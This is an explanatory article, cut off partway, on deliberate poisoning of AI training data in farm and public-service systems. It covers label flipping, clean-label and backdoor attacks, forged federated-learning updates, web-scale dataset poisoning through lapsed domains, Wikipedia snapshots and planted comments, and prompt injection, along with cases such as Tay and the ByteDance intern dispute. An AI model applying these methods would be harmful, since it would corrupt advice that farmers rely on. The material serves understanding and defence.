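# Deliberate poisoning of AI training data in agriculture and other public services: how it works, how it is detected and what the law provides

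## What training data poisoning is

Training data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the resulting artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves wrongly. Developers build most modern AI systems from large numbers of examples instead of writing rules for the task. A training program adjusts the model until its answers fit the examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence the answers without breaking into the finished system. Ministries, cooperatives and companies use such models to diagnose crop diseases, forecast harvests and check subsidy claims. Hospitals and electricity suppliers also use them.

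### How a model learns from examples

A phone app can name the disease on a maize leaf from a photo. To build one, the developer first collects a training set, for example 10,000 photos, each labelled by an agronomist as "healthy", "common rust" or "grey leaf spot". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the pixels of a photo as input and gives a probability for each label. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's answers are random too.

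The training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far an answer is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the photo's label. If the label is "common rust" and the model assigns rust a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program computes the loss on one batch of photos at a time and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, usually passing through the whole set many times. In symbols, it searches for the parameters θ that make the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) as small as possible, where xᵢ is a photo, yᵢ its label, f the model and ℓ the loss. The developer then tests the model on photos that were not used in training.

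This procedure never compares a label with the real leaf. Suppose the model gives a rusted leaf a probability of 0.9 for rust and 0.1 for healthy, but someone has changed the label to "healthy". The loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. The program treats the false label as correct and adjusts the parameters so that "healthy" becomes more likely for leaves that look like this one. The same happens when the label is a number, as in a model that predicts crop yield in tonnes per hectare.

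Few organisations today train a model from random parameters. Most start with a model that has already gone through pretraining on a very large general collection, such as millions of web images or much of the text on the internet. They then train it further on a smaller set for their own task, which is called fine-tuning. The leaf app might take its general skill with images from a downloaded model and use the 10,000 maize photos only to learn the last step, from image features to diseases. False data at either stage can then affect the app. In federated learning, the data are never collected in one place. Each farm trains a copy of the model on its own photos and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. This protects the farms' privacy, but it also means that nobody at the centre can look at the photos.

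### The kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. An inserted record might be a photo that the attacker uploads to a public collection. A modified record might be an agronomist's photo with some pixels changed or with its label replaced by a false one, which is called label flipping. The definition leaves out deletion, but deletion can have the same effect. If someone removes all of one district's photos of a new rust strain, the app may miss the strain there, and a defender checking for false records will find none because all the remaining records are true.

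Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. Each photo can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, and the model as a line separating dogs from parrots. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker swaps labels between the two groups, which tilts the line and increases errors everywhere. In targeted poisoning, the line stays almost where it was but bends around one particular dog, which the model now takes for a parrot. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, in this case a yellow sticker, to a small share of the training images and labels them all "parrot". The model still classifies ordinary photos well but answers "parrot" whenever the sticker appears.

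For the leaf app, untargeted poisoning would make diagnoses worse overall, which the developer would probably notice when testing. Targeted poisoning might cause an error on a single leaf. Subpopulation poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a variant of targeted poisoning, might cause errors on a whole group of similar records, such as every photo from one valley. A backdoor might make the app answer "healthy" for any leaf photographed with a certain coloured tag, which a seedling dealer could use to pass an inspection.

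Expert labelling stops plain label flipping but not clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the image but does not control the label. Cinà and colleagues describe one such method, called feature collision. The attacker picks a dog photo for the model to misclassify, then adds faint noise to a parrot photo until the model's internal description of it nearly matches that of the dog photo. A human labeller sees a parrot and correctly labels it "parrot". After training, the model classifies the dog photo as a parrot. The method fails if the developer also retrains the part of the model that produces the internal description, so it threatens only some kinds of fine-tuning.

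Researchers have also built poisoned data that makes a model slower and increases its electricity use, and data that makes it less fair between groups, both while largely preserving its accuracy. In federated learning, a participant can falsify the parameter changes it sends to the server instead of poisoning the data. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning, which is closely related to data poisoning and can have the same effects.

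### How researchers describe an attacker

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and access, and a claim that a system is "vulnerable to poisoning" means little without all three. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, further divides goals by whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input, and whether the attacker wants one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. A pesticide dealer who wants a crop diagnosis app to report the disease his product treats needs a specific error, while a saboteur can use any error.

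An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete (white-box) to almost none (black-box). An attacker who knows the clean data and the training method can treat the attack as two nested problems. The inner problem, which is also the developer's, is to find the parameters with the smallest loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned records. The outer problem is to choose the poisoned records so that the resulting model does as badly as possible on clean test data. Solving this exactly takes a great deal of computation for large models, since every change to the poisoned records changes the result of training. An attacker with less knowledge can gather similar data, train a substitute model, work out poisoned records against it and submit them to the real system, where they often work too. The sticker kind of backdoor needs almost none of this, because the attacker can choose any trigger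 without knowing the model.

An attacker's access may cover a share of the training records, which the survey sorts into up to 10%, up to 30% and more, with or without the labels. A backdoor also requires access to the inputs when the model is in use, since somebody has to show it the trigger. An outside contractor who does the whole training has the widest access. The contractor can use any data without the client ever seeing it, but the finished model still has to pass the client's accuracy test. A model damaged by ordinary untargeted poisoning would fail that test, so a dishonest contractor would have reason to prefer a backdoor.

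Published attacks often assume an attacker with more powers than a real one would have. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues discuss a clean-label method that works only if the attacker can alter the entire training set, and they call for more realistic assumptions. Laboratory success rates show what an attacker with the assumed powers could do. Whether anyone has such powers over a farm data set depends on how the data are collected.

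### What poisoning is not

Honest mistakes can also fill a training set with false records. *A review of remote sensing-based crop yield estimation* (Muhammad, Mashori and colleagues, 2026) describes how people have long measured yields by cutting sample plots, counting plants, judging by eye or asking farmers what they remember, and how easily a few plots misrepresent an uneven field. A yield model trained on such figures learns their errors. Poisoning differs in that it is intentional, and intent usually changes the pattern of the errors as well. Work cited in the *Wild Patterns* survey found that flipping labels at random can do far less damage than flipping the ones chosen to do the most damage, so scattered mistakes will tend to hurt a model less than an equal number of deliberate ones. But an agronomist who consistently confuses two diseases produces much the same data as an attacker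 who flips one label into the other, and an investigator may be unable to tell them apart from the records alone.

Evasion alters an input after training, when the model is in use, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A sticker on a stop sign can be used for either evasion or a backdoor attack. In evasion, the attacker searches for a sticker pattern that happens to make an unpoisoned model misread the sign, whereas in a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the sticker first and uses the training data to teach the model to respond to it.

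The same false sensor reading on a farm can be a false input or a poisoned training record, depending on how it is used. Irrigation advice may rely on the crop water stress index, which Muhammad and colleagues give as (T_C − T_WET) / (T_DRY − T_WET), where T_C is the measured temperature of the leaf canopy, T_WET that of a fully watered crop and T_DRY that of a severely dry one. With a canopy at 30 °C and reference values of 24 °C and 36 °C, the index is 0.5. If someone makes the sensor report 25 °C, the index drops to about 0.08 and the crop seems to need no water. The effect of this false input ends when the reading is corrected. But if the operator stores the reading and trains next season's model on it, it becomes a poisoned record, and correcting the sensor no longer removes its effect.

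Chatbots add two more cases that people often confuse with poisoning. A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page that the model reads. This is called prompt injection. It changes what the chatbot does while the model is processing that text but leaves the parameters unchanged. Many chatbots also look up documents before they answer, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, so a false page on pesticide doses, for example, can produce a false answer. Some researchers call this "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads, not its training. Deleting the false page from the chatbot's library should stop the bad answers,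 but if the text was used in pretraining, its effect on the parameters remains. The same page can be used for both indirect prompt injection and poisoning if the chatbot looks it up and a developer also collects it for training.

### From spam filters to language models

Poisoning began as a computer security problem. In the early 2000s spammers padded their messages with innocent words to slip past filters that learned from users' mail. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues showed that fake network traffic could mislead a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues sent a spam filter messages full of words from ordinary mail, so that it began to reject legitimate messages. By 2012 researchers had expressed the attack in a general mathematical form, the nested problem described above. In 2016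 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, less than 24 hours after users began feeding it offensive material. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to distort Gmail's spam filter. Targeted and backdoor poisoning first appeared in research papers in 2017. The backdoor example was BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues taught a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Language models later created more opportunities for poisoning, because their developers gather text from sources that nobody can check in full. In laboratory tests, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in one.

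### AI systems in agriculture

The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve chatbots, email filters and a malware-checking service, and none comes from a farm. They warn that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. But the systems they list all kept learning after release from what outsiders sent them, as do agricultural systems that update each season on farmers' photos and readings.

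| Use | Typical training data | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pest and disease diagnosis | Photos with an expert's diagnosis | The name of a disease, often with a treatment |
| Yield forecasts | Satellite, drone and weather data with measured harvests | Expected tonnes per hectare for a field or district |
| Irrigation and fertiliser advice | Soil, canopy and nutrient readings | How much to apply, and when |
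| Insurance and subsidy checks | Field images with past claims and inspection results | A claim accepted or marked for inspection |
| Advisory chatbots | Web text, then local manuals and sample answers | Written advice, sometimes in a local language |

Farm data may come from thousands of growers, field officers, cooperatives and sensor suppliers, whereas a typical commercial system, such as a bank's fraud detector, learns largely from the bank's own records. Cinà and colleagues observe that many organisations can't afford to collect and label data under controlled conditions, which pushes them towards outside sources. A regional ministry or a cooperative is likely to be in this position, and is also unlikely to employ anyone to look for attacks on its data.

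The size of the dataset also matters. A national photo collection may be large, but the part that covers one crop disease in one region can be very small. Twenty poisoned photos are 0.002% of a set of a million but 10% of a set of 200. In yield forecasting, the satellite images may cover a whole province while the measured harvests used as labels come from a modest number of plots, so a few false measurements can affect the forecast for a large area.

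A bank can check a fraud alert against the customer's account, but a farmer often consults an app because no agronomist is within reach, and so has little to check its advice against. Muhammad and colleagues report that few farmers have taken up drones, partly because they lack the training to interpret the data. The same lack of training would make it hard for them to question a model's interpretation. When a crop does badly, weather or pests could also be the cause. A yield prediction can be checked accurately only by weighing the harvest, long after the season's decisions on water and fertiliser have been made.

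## How false data enters the training sets of farm and other public-service systems

False data can enter the training set of a yield model or crop disease app through field sensors, farmers' photos, public data sets, other farms' model updates, user feedback, web text or the developer's own staff, who handle all the data. Different people control each route and have different reasons to abuse it. Researchers have mostly described what could happen on farms, so most of the real cases below come from technology companies.

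### Field sensors and weather stations

A soil moisture reading passes through several systems before it reaches a model. A probe in the field sends it by radio to a gateway, which forwards it over the internet to a storage service, and an application then turns the stored readings into advice. Alahmadi, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-Security Threats and Side-Channel Attacks for Digital Agriculture*, treat these as four layers with separate weaknesses. The farmer usually owns the probe and the gateway, the supplier often runs the storage, and a public agency or a company may run the nearest weather station. Someone with access to the storage can change years of readings from many farms, and so has far more influence over a model than someone at a probe, who can falsify the readings of only one field.

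Sensors are the easiest part of a farm system to reach. Alahmadi and colleagues describe them as cheap, battery-powered devices with little computing power that stand unattended outdoors. Over the years, technicians, tradespeople and service providers gain access to them. Their review cites an audit of six dairy farms in Finland, where most of the networking equipment was physically unsecured and still had its factory-set passwords. Six farms are too few to represent the whole sector, but an outsider needs little skill to exploit a factory password.

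Encryption and passwords protect a reading only from the moment the sensor takes it. Anyone who changes the conditions around the sensor, for instance by wetting the soil next to it, makes it send a false value that passes every later security check.

The main American study of these threats is the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program's *Threats to Precision Agriculture* (2018). Its 11 team members came from government and business, including the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the farm supplier CHS. Homeland Security released the study, and a notice from the government's cybersecurity centre, CISA's *Cybersecurity Threats to Precision Agriculture*, advised system administrators to apply its recommendations. The team visited and interviewed several large farms and makers of farm technology around the United States, but did not test equipment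 or count attacks. The study's eight threat scenarios are hypothetical. They fall into three groups, and the team based at least one scenario in each group wholly or partly on real events, without identifying which. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Team Reported Precision Ag Threat in 2018* accurately says that the members outlined the threats "as they perceived them".

In one scenario, a farmer with land in several counties connects soil moisture sensors to machines that water the crop automatically. A neighbour hacks one of the sensors so that it keeps reporting dry soil, and the machine floods the field. In another, a sensor in an automated dairy barn gives false readings, and the temperature or feeding changes fast enough to harm the cows. The team also imagined someone altering a competitor's breeding records so that the competitor misses the days when the animals can conceive. It pointed out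 that a faulty sensor can do the same damage as a hacked one.

In all of these scenarios the false data causes harm directly, before any model has learned from it. The team wrote that rogue data could reach a machine learning system. It noted in a single sentence that someone can make an algorithm predict badly by manipulating its training data, but gave no farm example. Its main worry about machine learning was careless modelling, such as using data distorted by one freak storm, and it expected that problem to grow.

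A false reading that causes a field to flood will probably lead to an inspection, and the farmer may then delete it before anyone trains a model on it. A small, steady error is more likely to stay in the archive. Alahmadi and colleagues note that the effects of a poor soil analysis may go unnoticed for many weeks, by which time they are hard to correct.

Neighbours and competitors could gain by spoiling one farm's results. Farmers could also gain by falsifying their own readings, since some insurance policies pay out according to measured rainfall. Prosecutors have brought cases over falsified rain gauges and air monitors. People who tamper with a gauge for money may never think about the models later trained on its readings. Commodity traders also have an interest. The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program team learned of one company that had received offers to sell its farm data secretly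 to commodity brokers or hedge funds. Those buyers wanted genuine data, but a trader who profits from knowing the harvest early could also profit from a forecast that misleads everyone else.

Alahmadi and colleagues cite no confirmed case in which someone poisoned the training data of a farm AI system. They mention attacks on food companies, such as the meatpacker JBS and the Australian drinks company Lion, but these were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The reasons to take poisoning seriously on farms are therefore known weaknesses and informed opinion about who might exploit them.

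### Photos and reports sent in by farmers

A farmer who uploads a photo to a diagnosis app also supplies the location, date and crop variety, and perhaps a note on which treatment worked. An agronomist who labels the photo can check the disease but usually has no way to check the rest, so a genuine, correctly labelled photo of rust can still carry a false location. If a ministry uses such photos to train a model that predicts outbreaks, it trains the model on cases of rust in a district the disease has not reached.

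Anyone with an account can upload false data. The operator can limit this by tying accounts to registered farms, but if an app accepts anonymous uploads, one person can pose as many farmers. False uploads have the most effect when the training set is small.

Farmers have reason to exaggerate damage when compensation or drought relief depends on it. They also have reason to hide a disease, because an official report can lead to a ban on moving animals, a cull or the loss of a buyer. Farmers who hide a disease send no report, so a model trained on the reports underestimates how common the disease is. Grain merchants gain when the official harvest forecast is too high, because prices then tend to fall, while people selling crops gain when it is too low.

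Such behaviour is not always poisoning in the sense used here. A farmer who overstates losses on an insurance form intends to deceive the insurer. If the insurer later trains a model on old claims, the false claim distorts the model too, but only as a side effect. Whoever defends the model has to deal with the false record whatever the farmer intended, but a court may have to establish intent.

The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program team ranked the deliberate falsification of data to disrupt the crop or livestock sector as the highest-impact threat in its study. In its scenario, an attacker who objects to the use of antibiotics in meat steals health records from large cattle ranches, alters them to suggest foot-and-mouth disease and publishes them online. Officials would need weeks of laboratory and field work to show that there was no outbreak, because they would have to account for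 every animal in the herds. Meanwhile, other countries might stop importing American beef. The team considered the attack easy, since an attacker could also invent realistic records without stealing any.

The attack targets public trust and needs no AI. The false reports could still enter a model's training data if an agency trains an outbreak forecast on published disease reports. The agency would then have to correct the false reports publicly and remove them from its training data. A developer elsewhere who had already copied them might never learn of the correction.

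### Shared public data sets

Many developers start from data that others have collected. PlantVillage, a free collection of more than 50,000 photos of healthy and diseased leaves, has long been a common starting point for crop disease models. The university or agency that builds such a collection controls its contents at first, but after publication other people copy it, resize the images, correct labels, merge it with other collections and post their own versions on sharing sites. A developer who downloads one of these versions relies on the person who made it, often without knowing who that is.

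Someone who poisons a popular data collection may reach many models at once, but can't choose who uses it or what other data they mix with it. A pesticide dealer who wants to influence one cooperative's app would probably find it easier to send photos to that cooperative. A shared collection is a more natural target for a vandal, for a rival who wants to discredit the collection, or for a government that wants to weaken another country's systems.

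Some very large image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that some of the domain names on these lists have lapsed. Anyone who buys one can change what appears at the old addresses, so developers may receive different images from those the curator checked. The researchers estimated that in 2022 they could have poisoned 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections, for about $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

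A regional set of leaf photos is unlikely to be a list of links. The risk reaches farms indirectly, through downloaded models that other developers pretrained on link-based collections, and a cooperative using such a model can't inspect the pretraining data because it never received it.

### Model updates from other farms

In federated learning, each farm controls its own data and the parameter changes it sends to the central server. The server commonly averages these changes, giving more weight to farms that report more records. The new parameters are θ + Σ (nₖ/N) Δₖ, where θ denotes the old parameters, Δₖ the change sent by farm k, nₖ the number of records farm k reports and N the total over all farms.

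Suppose that 50 farms take part and each has 200 photos. Each farm then has a weight of 200/10,000, or 2%. If one farm reports 5,000 photos and the server accepts that number, the total rises to 14,800 and that farm's weight rises to about 34%. The server can't count photos that never leave the farm, so the reported counts that set the weights may be false. Hospitals that train shared diagnostic models without pooling patient records have the same problem.

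A farm that takes part in such a scheme also uses the resulting model, so a general loss of accuracy would hurt the attacker too. A dishonest farm would benefit more from targeted poisoning, which might cause errors on a crop variety that only its competitors grow.

The supplier of the app or machinery usually writes the software that computes these updates, and one supplier may serve hundreds of participating farms. A dishonest employee of the supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could falsify the updates of all those farms without any farmer noticing. The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program team did not discuss federated learning, but it warned that farmers depend on a small number of technology companies, however good or bad those companies' security is. The team also raised the possibility that foreign makers of farm equipment leave hidden access in their products.

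### Feedback from users

A chatbot operator may ask users to rate answers and then fine-tune the model on the answers they liked. Each user controls a small part of this data, and the operator decides whether to train on it. Sellers of farm inputs have a motive to skew the ratings. If the staff of a fertiliser company praise every answer that recommends its product, the next version of the chatbot may recommend it more often. Pranksters and political activists may also skew the ratings, since taking part is free.

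The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Microsoft had said it would become smarter through conversation. Users organised on message boards to feed it racist and sexist statements, and it soon began to produce similar ones. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness in the program.

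Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its fame suggests, because some of its worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user asked it to repeat. Copying a sentence involves no learning, and Microsoft did not separate the copied messages from the learned ones in its apology. The case does show that people can quickly organise against a system that takes input directly from the public, and that they may do so for amusement. Microsoft could see the problem at once because Tay posted in public. A farm chatbot answers each user privately, so the operator might discover a similar change only when somebody complains.

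Routine decisions can also enter a training set as feedback. Suppose an agency checks subsidy claims with a model that learns from past decisions. If inspectors approve a fraudulent claim, the agency records it as honest, and the next version of the model becomes slightly more likely to accept claims like it. A group that submits many similar false claims and gets some approved improves its chances in later years.

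### Insiders

The staff who collect, label, store and load training data can change it, and their changes look like ordinary work. In agriculture, these staff include field officers who weigh the crop from sample plots, agronomists who label photos and programmers who maintain the database. Some work for outside firms. The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program team noted that start-ups and university extension programmes, which give farmers technical advice, had built many of the apps farmers use and had outsourced the programming. An insider might act for a bribe, out of anger at an employer or to damage a colleague's project.

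A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, shows how hard such acts can be to detect and classify. In August 2024 the company dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern and postgraduate student at Peking University, and the Chinese press called the affair a "poisoning". In November ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with the code of a model training project in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated. The company said that this had affected one research project and no official ones. It called rumours that he had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost it millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern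 For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he then used a program, written with the help of a GPT model, to stop or jam that intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He called this wrong and immature. He rejected the word "poisoning", according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese analysis that compares the competing accounts.

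Some of Tian's former colleagues give a different account in a document that circulated after the podcast, which three of them signed. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, sets out their allegations. They say that the interference lasted four months and affected LlamaGen, an intern-led study that used no more than 100 processors, and later Goku, a large video-generation project. From May to July 2024 the Goku team kept running into faults that appeared on only a few machines and did not always recur. The team could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was to blame. They say that Tian attended the meetings at which the team looked for the cause.

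On 30 July a team member found altered code on one machine, in the DataLoader of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models. The DataLoader reads records from storage and passes them to the training program in batches. The colleagues say only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. They say they found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory the next day, some of which affected how training examples were selected. 凤凰网科技 checked the public profiles of the three named witnesses and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku. It took this as partial support for the document. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had replied to the new allegations when the report appeared.

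The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. 凤凰网科技 reported that Tian also forfeited his intern pay, while Tian said the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

The conduct that Tian admits, stopping jobs, is not data poisoning, because it wastes time and money without teaching a model anything false. The alleged change to the DataLoader comes closer, because altering that component can change what a model learns from while leaving the stored data set untouched. This can affect the model in the same way as poisoned records, but an inspector who examines only the stored records will find nothing wrong. In a cooperative or a ministry, the one or two people who maintain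 the training program would have this kind of access.

### Text on the web

Advisory chatbots start from language models that developers pretrained on billions of web pages. Site owners control most of the text on their sites, but on many pages outsiders can add comments, forum posts or encyclopedia edits. A pesticide maker could gain if chatbots recommended its products, and a government could gain if they repeated its propaganda. Some authors who object to AI companies copying their work have poisoned it in protest.

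Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data, usually from copies that its operator publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers quickly correct most vandalism on the live site, but a false edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. The researchers showed that an attacker could predict the timing of a copy well enough to get false edits into it.

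The Pravda network, roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, is the best-known campaign that may target AI systems. The French government's agency against foreign disinformation exposed it in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so the group suggested that the articles were meant for the programs that collect text for language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to articles on the network's sites.

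Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubted this conclusion in a 2025 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They questioned four popular chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to mark a claim as disputed. They argued that the chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so that a search turned up little else. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the two results, since NewsGuard picked claims it knew the network had promoted.

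Neither test shows that the network has poisoned a model, because the chatbots may have found the articles through a web search while answering. To show that the network had influenced a model's parameters, researchers would need to test models with search switched off or find the articles in a training set, and most large developers do not publish theirs.

Text can drop out at several stages between a web page and a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates these losses for public comments. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, and put them through the filters of Dolma 3, an openly published training set. Each share in the table is a share of what survived the previous stage.

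| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes a check that it is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes an automatic quality score | 47.1% |

The last three shares multiply to about 5.5%, which Graf and colleagues give as the chance of surviving the filters. The estimate for the whole chain is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, though the introduction to their paper gives 0.15%. They compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

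Researchers simulated the attack without posting anything on real websites. In stored copies of web pages, they replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words per pair, then ran the altered pages through the extraction software and the filters. To check that posting works, they set up private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, with default settings. It accepted their comments without a login. Of the inserted texts, 5.5% survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of the comments they replaced. The filters assess each page as a whole, and one added comment changes a page little.

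The 0.13% figure is the share of all crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the training set if an attacker commented on every page with a comment section. No realistic attacker would come near that, so the comparison with Wikipedia concerns the maximum exposure, not the size of a likely attack. A single comment already on a crawled page has a much higher chance of reaching the training set, about 4% (0.719 × 0.055). Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At 0.13%, an attacker who chose pages without regard to whether they had comments would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the training set. The researchers consider this feasible with automated commenting.

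Two of the researchers' choices probably make the estimate too high. They counted every page with comments as open to an attacker, although many sites hold comments for approval, require a login or block automated posting, and the stored copy of a page may not show these measures. They also started from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, which ignores the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker has posted. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have hidden protections and that they tested only one set of filters. Other developers use different filters, which could raise or lower the result.

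Comments that enter the training data may not affect a model, but the researchers did find a shift in the small models that they trained on such text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When the researchers tested this step, it removed attacks that depend on strange strings of characters or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Planting text through advertisements failed completely, because an advert usually appears only after the visitor's browser has run the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens.

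Farm chatbots that answer in local languages may be more exposed than these figures suggest. The English check in Dolma 3 removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, so the estimate doesn't cover other languages. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text in a language with little material online. Strict filters might also leave developers too little text in such a language to train on. If only a few hundred pages in that language discuss crop diseases, one pesticide company's website could supply a noticeable part of them without hiding anything.

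## What poisoned data does to a model and how much of it is needed

How far a false record in a training set shifts the model depends on where it lies among the true records, how many of those bear on the same question, and what the attacker wants the model to do. Some attacks need a sizeable share of the data, so they become expensive as data sets grow. Others have worked with a few hundred false records in data sets of very different sizes.

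### A worked example with nitrogen and yield

Researchers write the attacker's nested problem as a formula with two levels. The attacker looks for the poisoned records P that

maximise L(V; θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(C ∪ P; θ).

C stands for the clean training records, V for a set of clean test records, θ for the model's parameters and L for the average loss. The first half of the formula describes the attacker's goal, and the second half describes the developer's ordinary training. The attacker faces limits, such as how many records P can contain and which values the developer would find believable.

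A very small yield model shows both levels. Suppose five trial plots received 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare and yielded 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 tonnes per hectare. Least squares, the usual way to fit a straight line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope is Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)², where x is the dose, y the yield, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For these plots the slope is 500 / 25,000, or 0.02, so each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds 20 kg of grain.

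Now someone adds a sixth record, a plot that supposedly received 200 kg of nitrogen and yielded only 2 tonnes. The average dose rises to 116.7 kg and the average yield falls to 5.33 tonnes. The two sums become 166.7 and 33,333, and the slope drops to 0.005. According to the new line, each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds only 5 kg of grain.

The dose the model recommends to the farmer depends on prices. If nitrogen costs $1.20 per kilogram and grain sells for $0.20 per kilogram, a kilogram of nitrogen has to produce at least 6 kg of grain to pay for itself. With the true slope of 20 kg, the model recommends the highest dose in the trial, but with the poisoned slope, which is below 6 kg, it recommends no nitrogen.

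| False record added to the five plots | Fitted line (N in kg/ha) | Average squared error on the five true plots | Advice at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 0.02 N | 0 | 200 kg/ha |
| 100 kg/ha, 2 t/ha | 3.33 + 0.02 N | 0.44 | 200 kg/ha |
| 200 kg/ha, 2 t/ha | 4.75 + 0.005 N | 1.69 | No nitrogen |

The middle row contains the same false yield at a different dose. It lowers the whole line by two-thirds of a tonne but doesn't change the slope, so the harvest forecast is wrong but the fertiliser advice is still right. If the attacker may report any dose from 0 to 200 kg and any yield from 2 to 8 tonnes, the record in the last row does the most damage. A fertiliser dealer would want a steeper slope and could raise it to 0.03 by reporting 12 tonnes at 200 kg.

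A farmer who follows the poisoned advice harvests 4 tonnes per hectare instead of 8. That costs $800 in grain and saves $240 in fertiliser, a net loss of $560 per hectare, or about $22,400 on 40 hectares (roughly 100 acres). The loss comes from the wrong dose, so it would be the same if a broken spreader or a hacked controller had left out the fertiliser. It is also close to a worst case, because a straight-line model can only recommend the maximum dose or none. Real yields level off at high doses, so a realistic model would move the farmer from one moderate dose to another, and the loss would be smaller.

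A false record has less effect when there are more true ones. With ten plots at each dose, 50 in all, one false record lowers the slope only to about 0.018, and with 500 plots the change is tiny. To bring the slope back down to 0.005, the attacker would need 10 false records against 50 true ones, or 100 against 500, so in this model the result depends on the share of records that are false. The advice, however, changes abruptly. With 50 true plots, eight copies of the false record leave the slope at 0.007, still above the 0.006 at which nitrogen pays. A ninth copy lowers the slope to just under 0.006, and the recommendation drops from 200 kg to zero.

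### Experiments on measurements and images

Few researchers have published controlled experiments on poisoning leaf-disease photos, yield records or federated learning between farms. Most of the numbers on poisoning come from systems structured like those on farms, and the closest match is a power plant.

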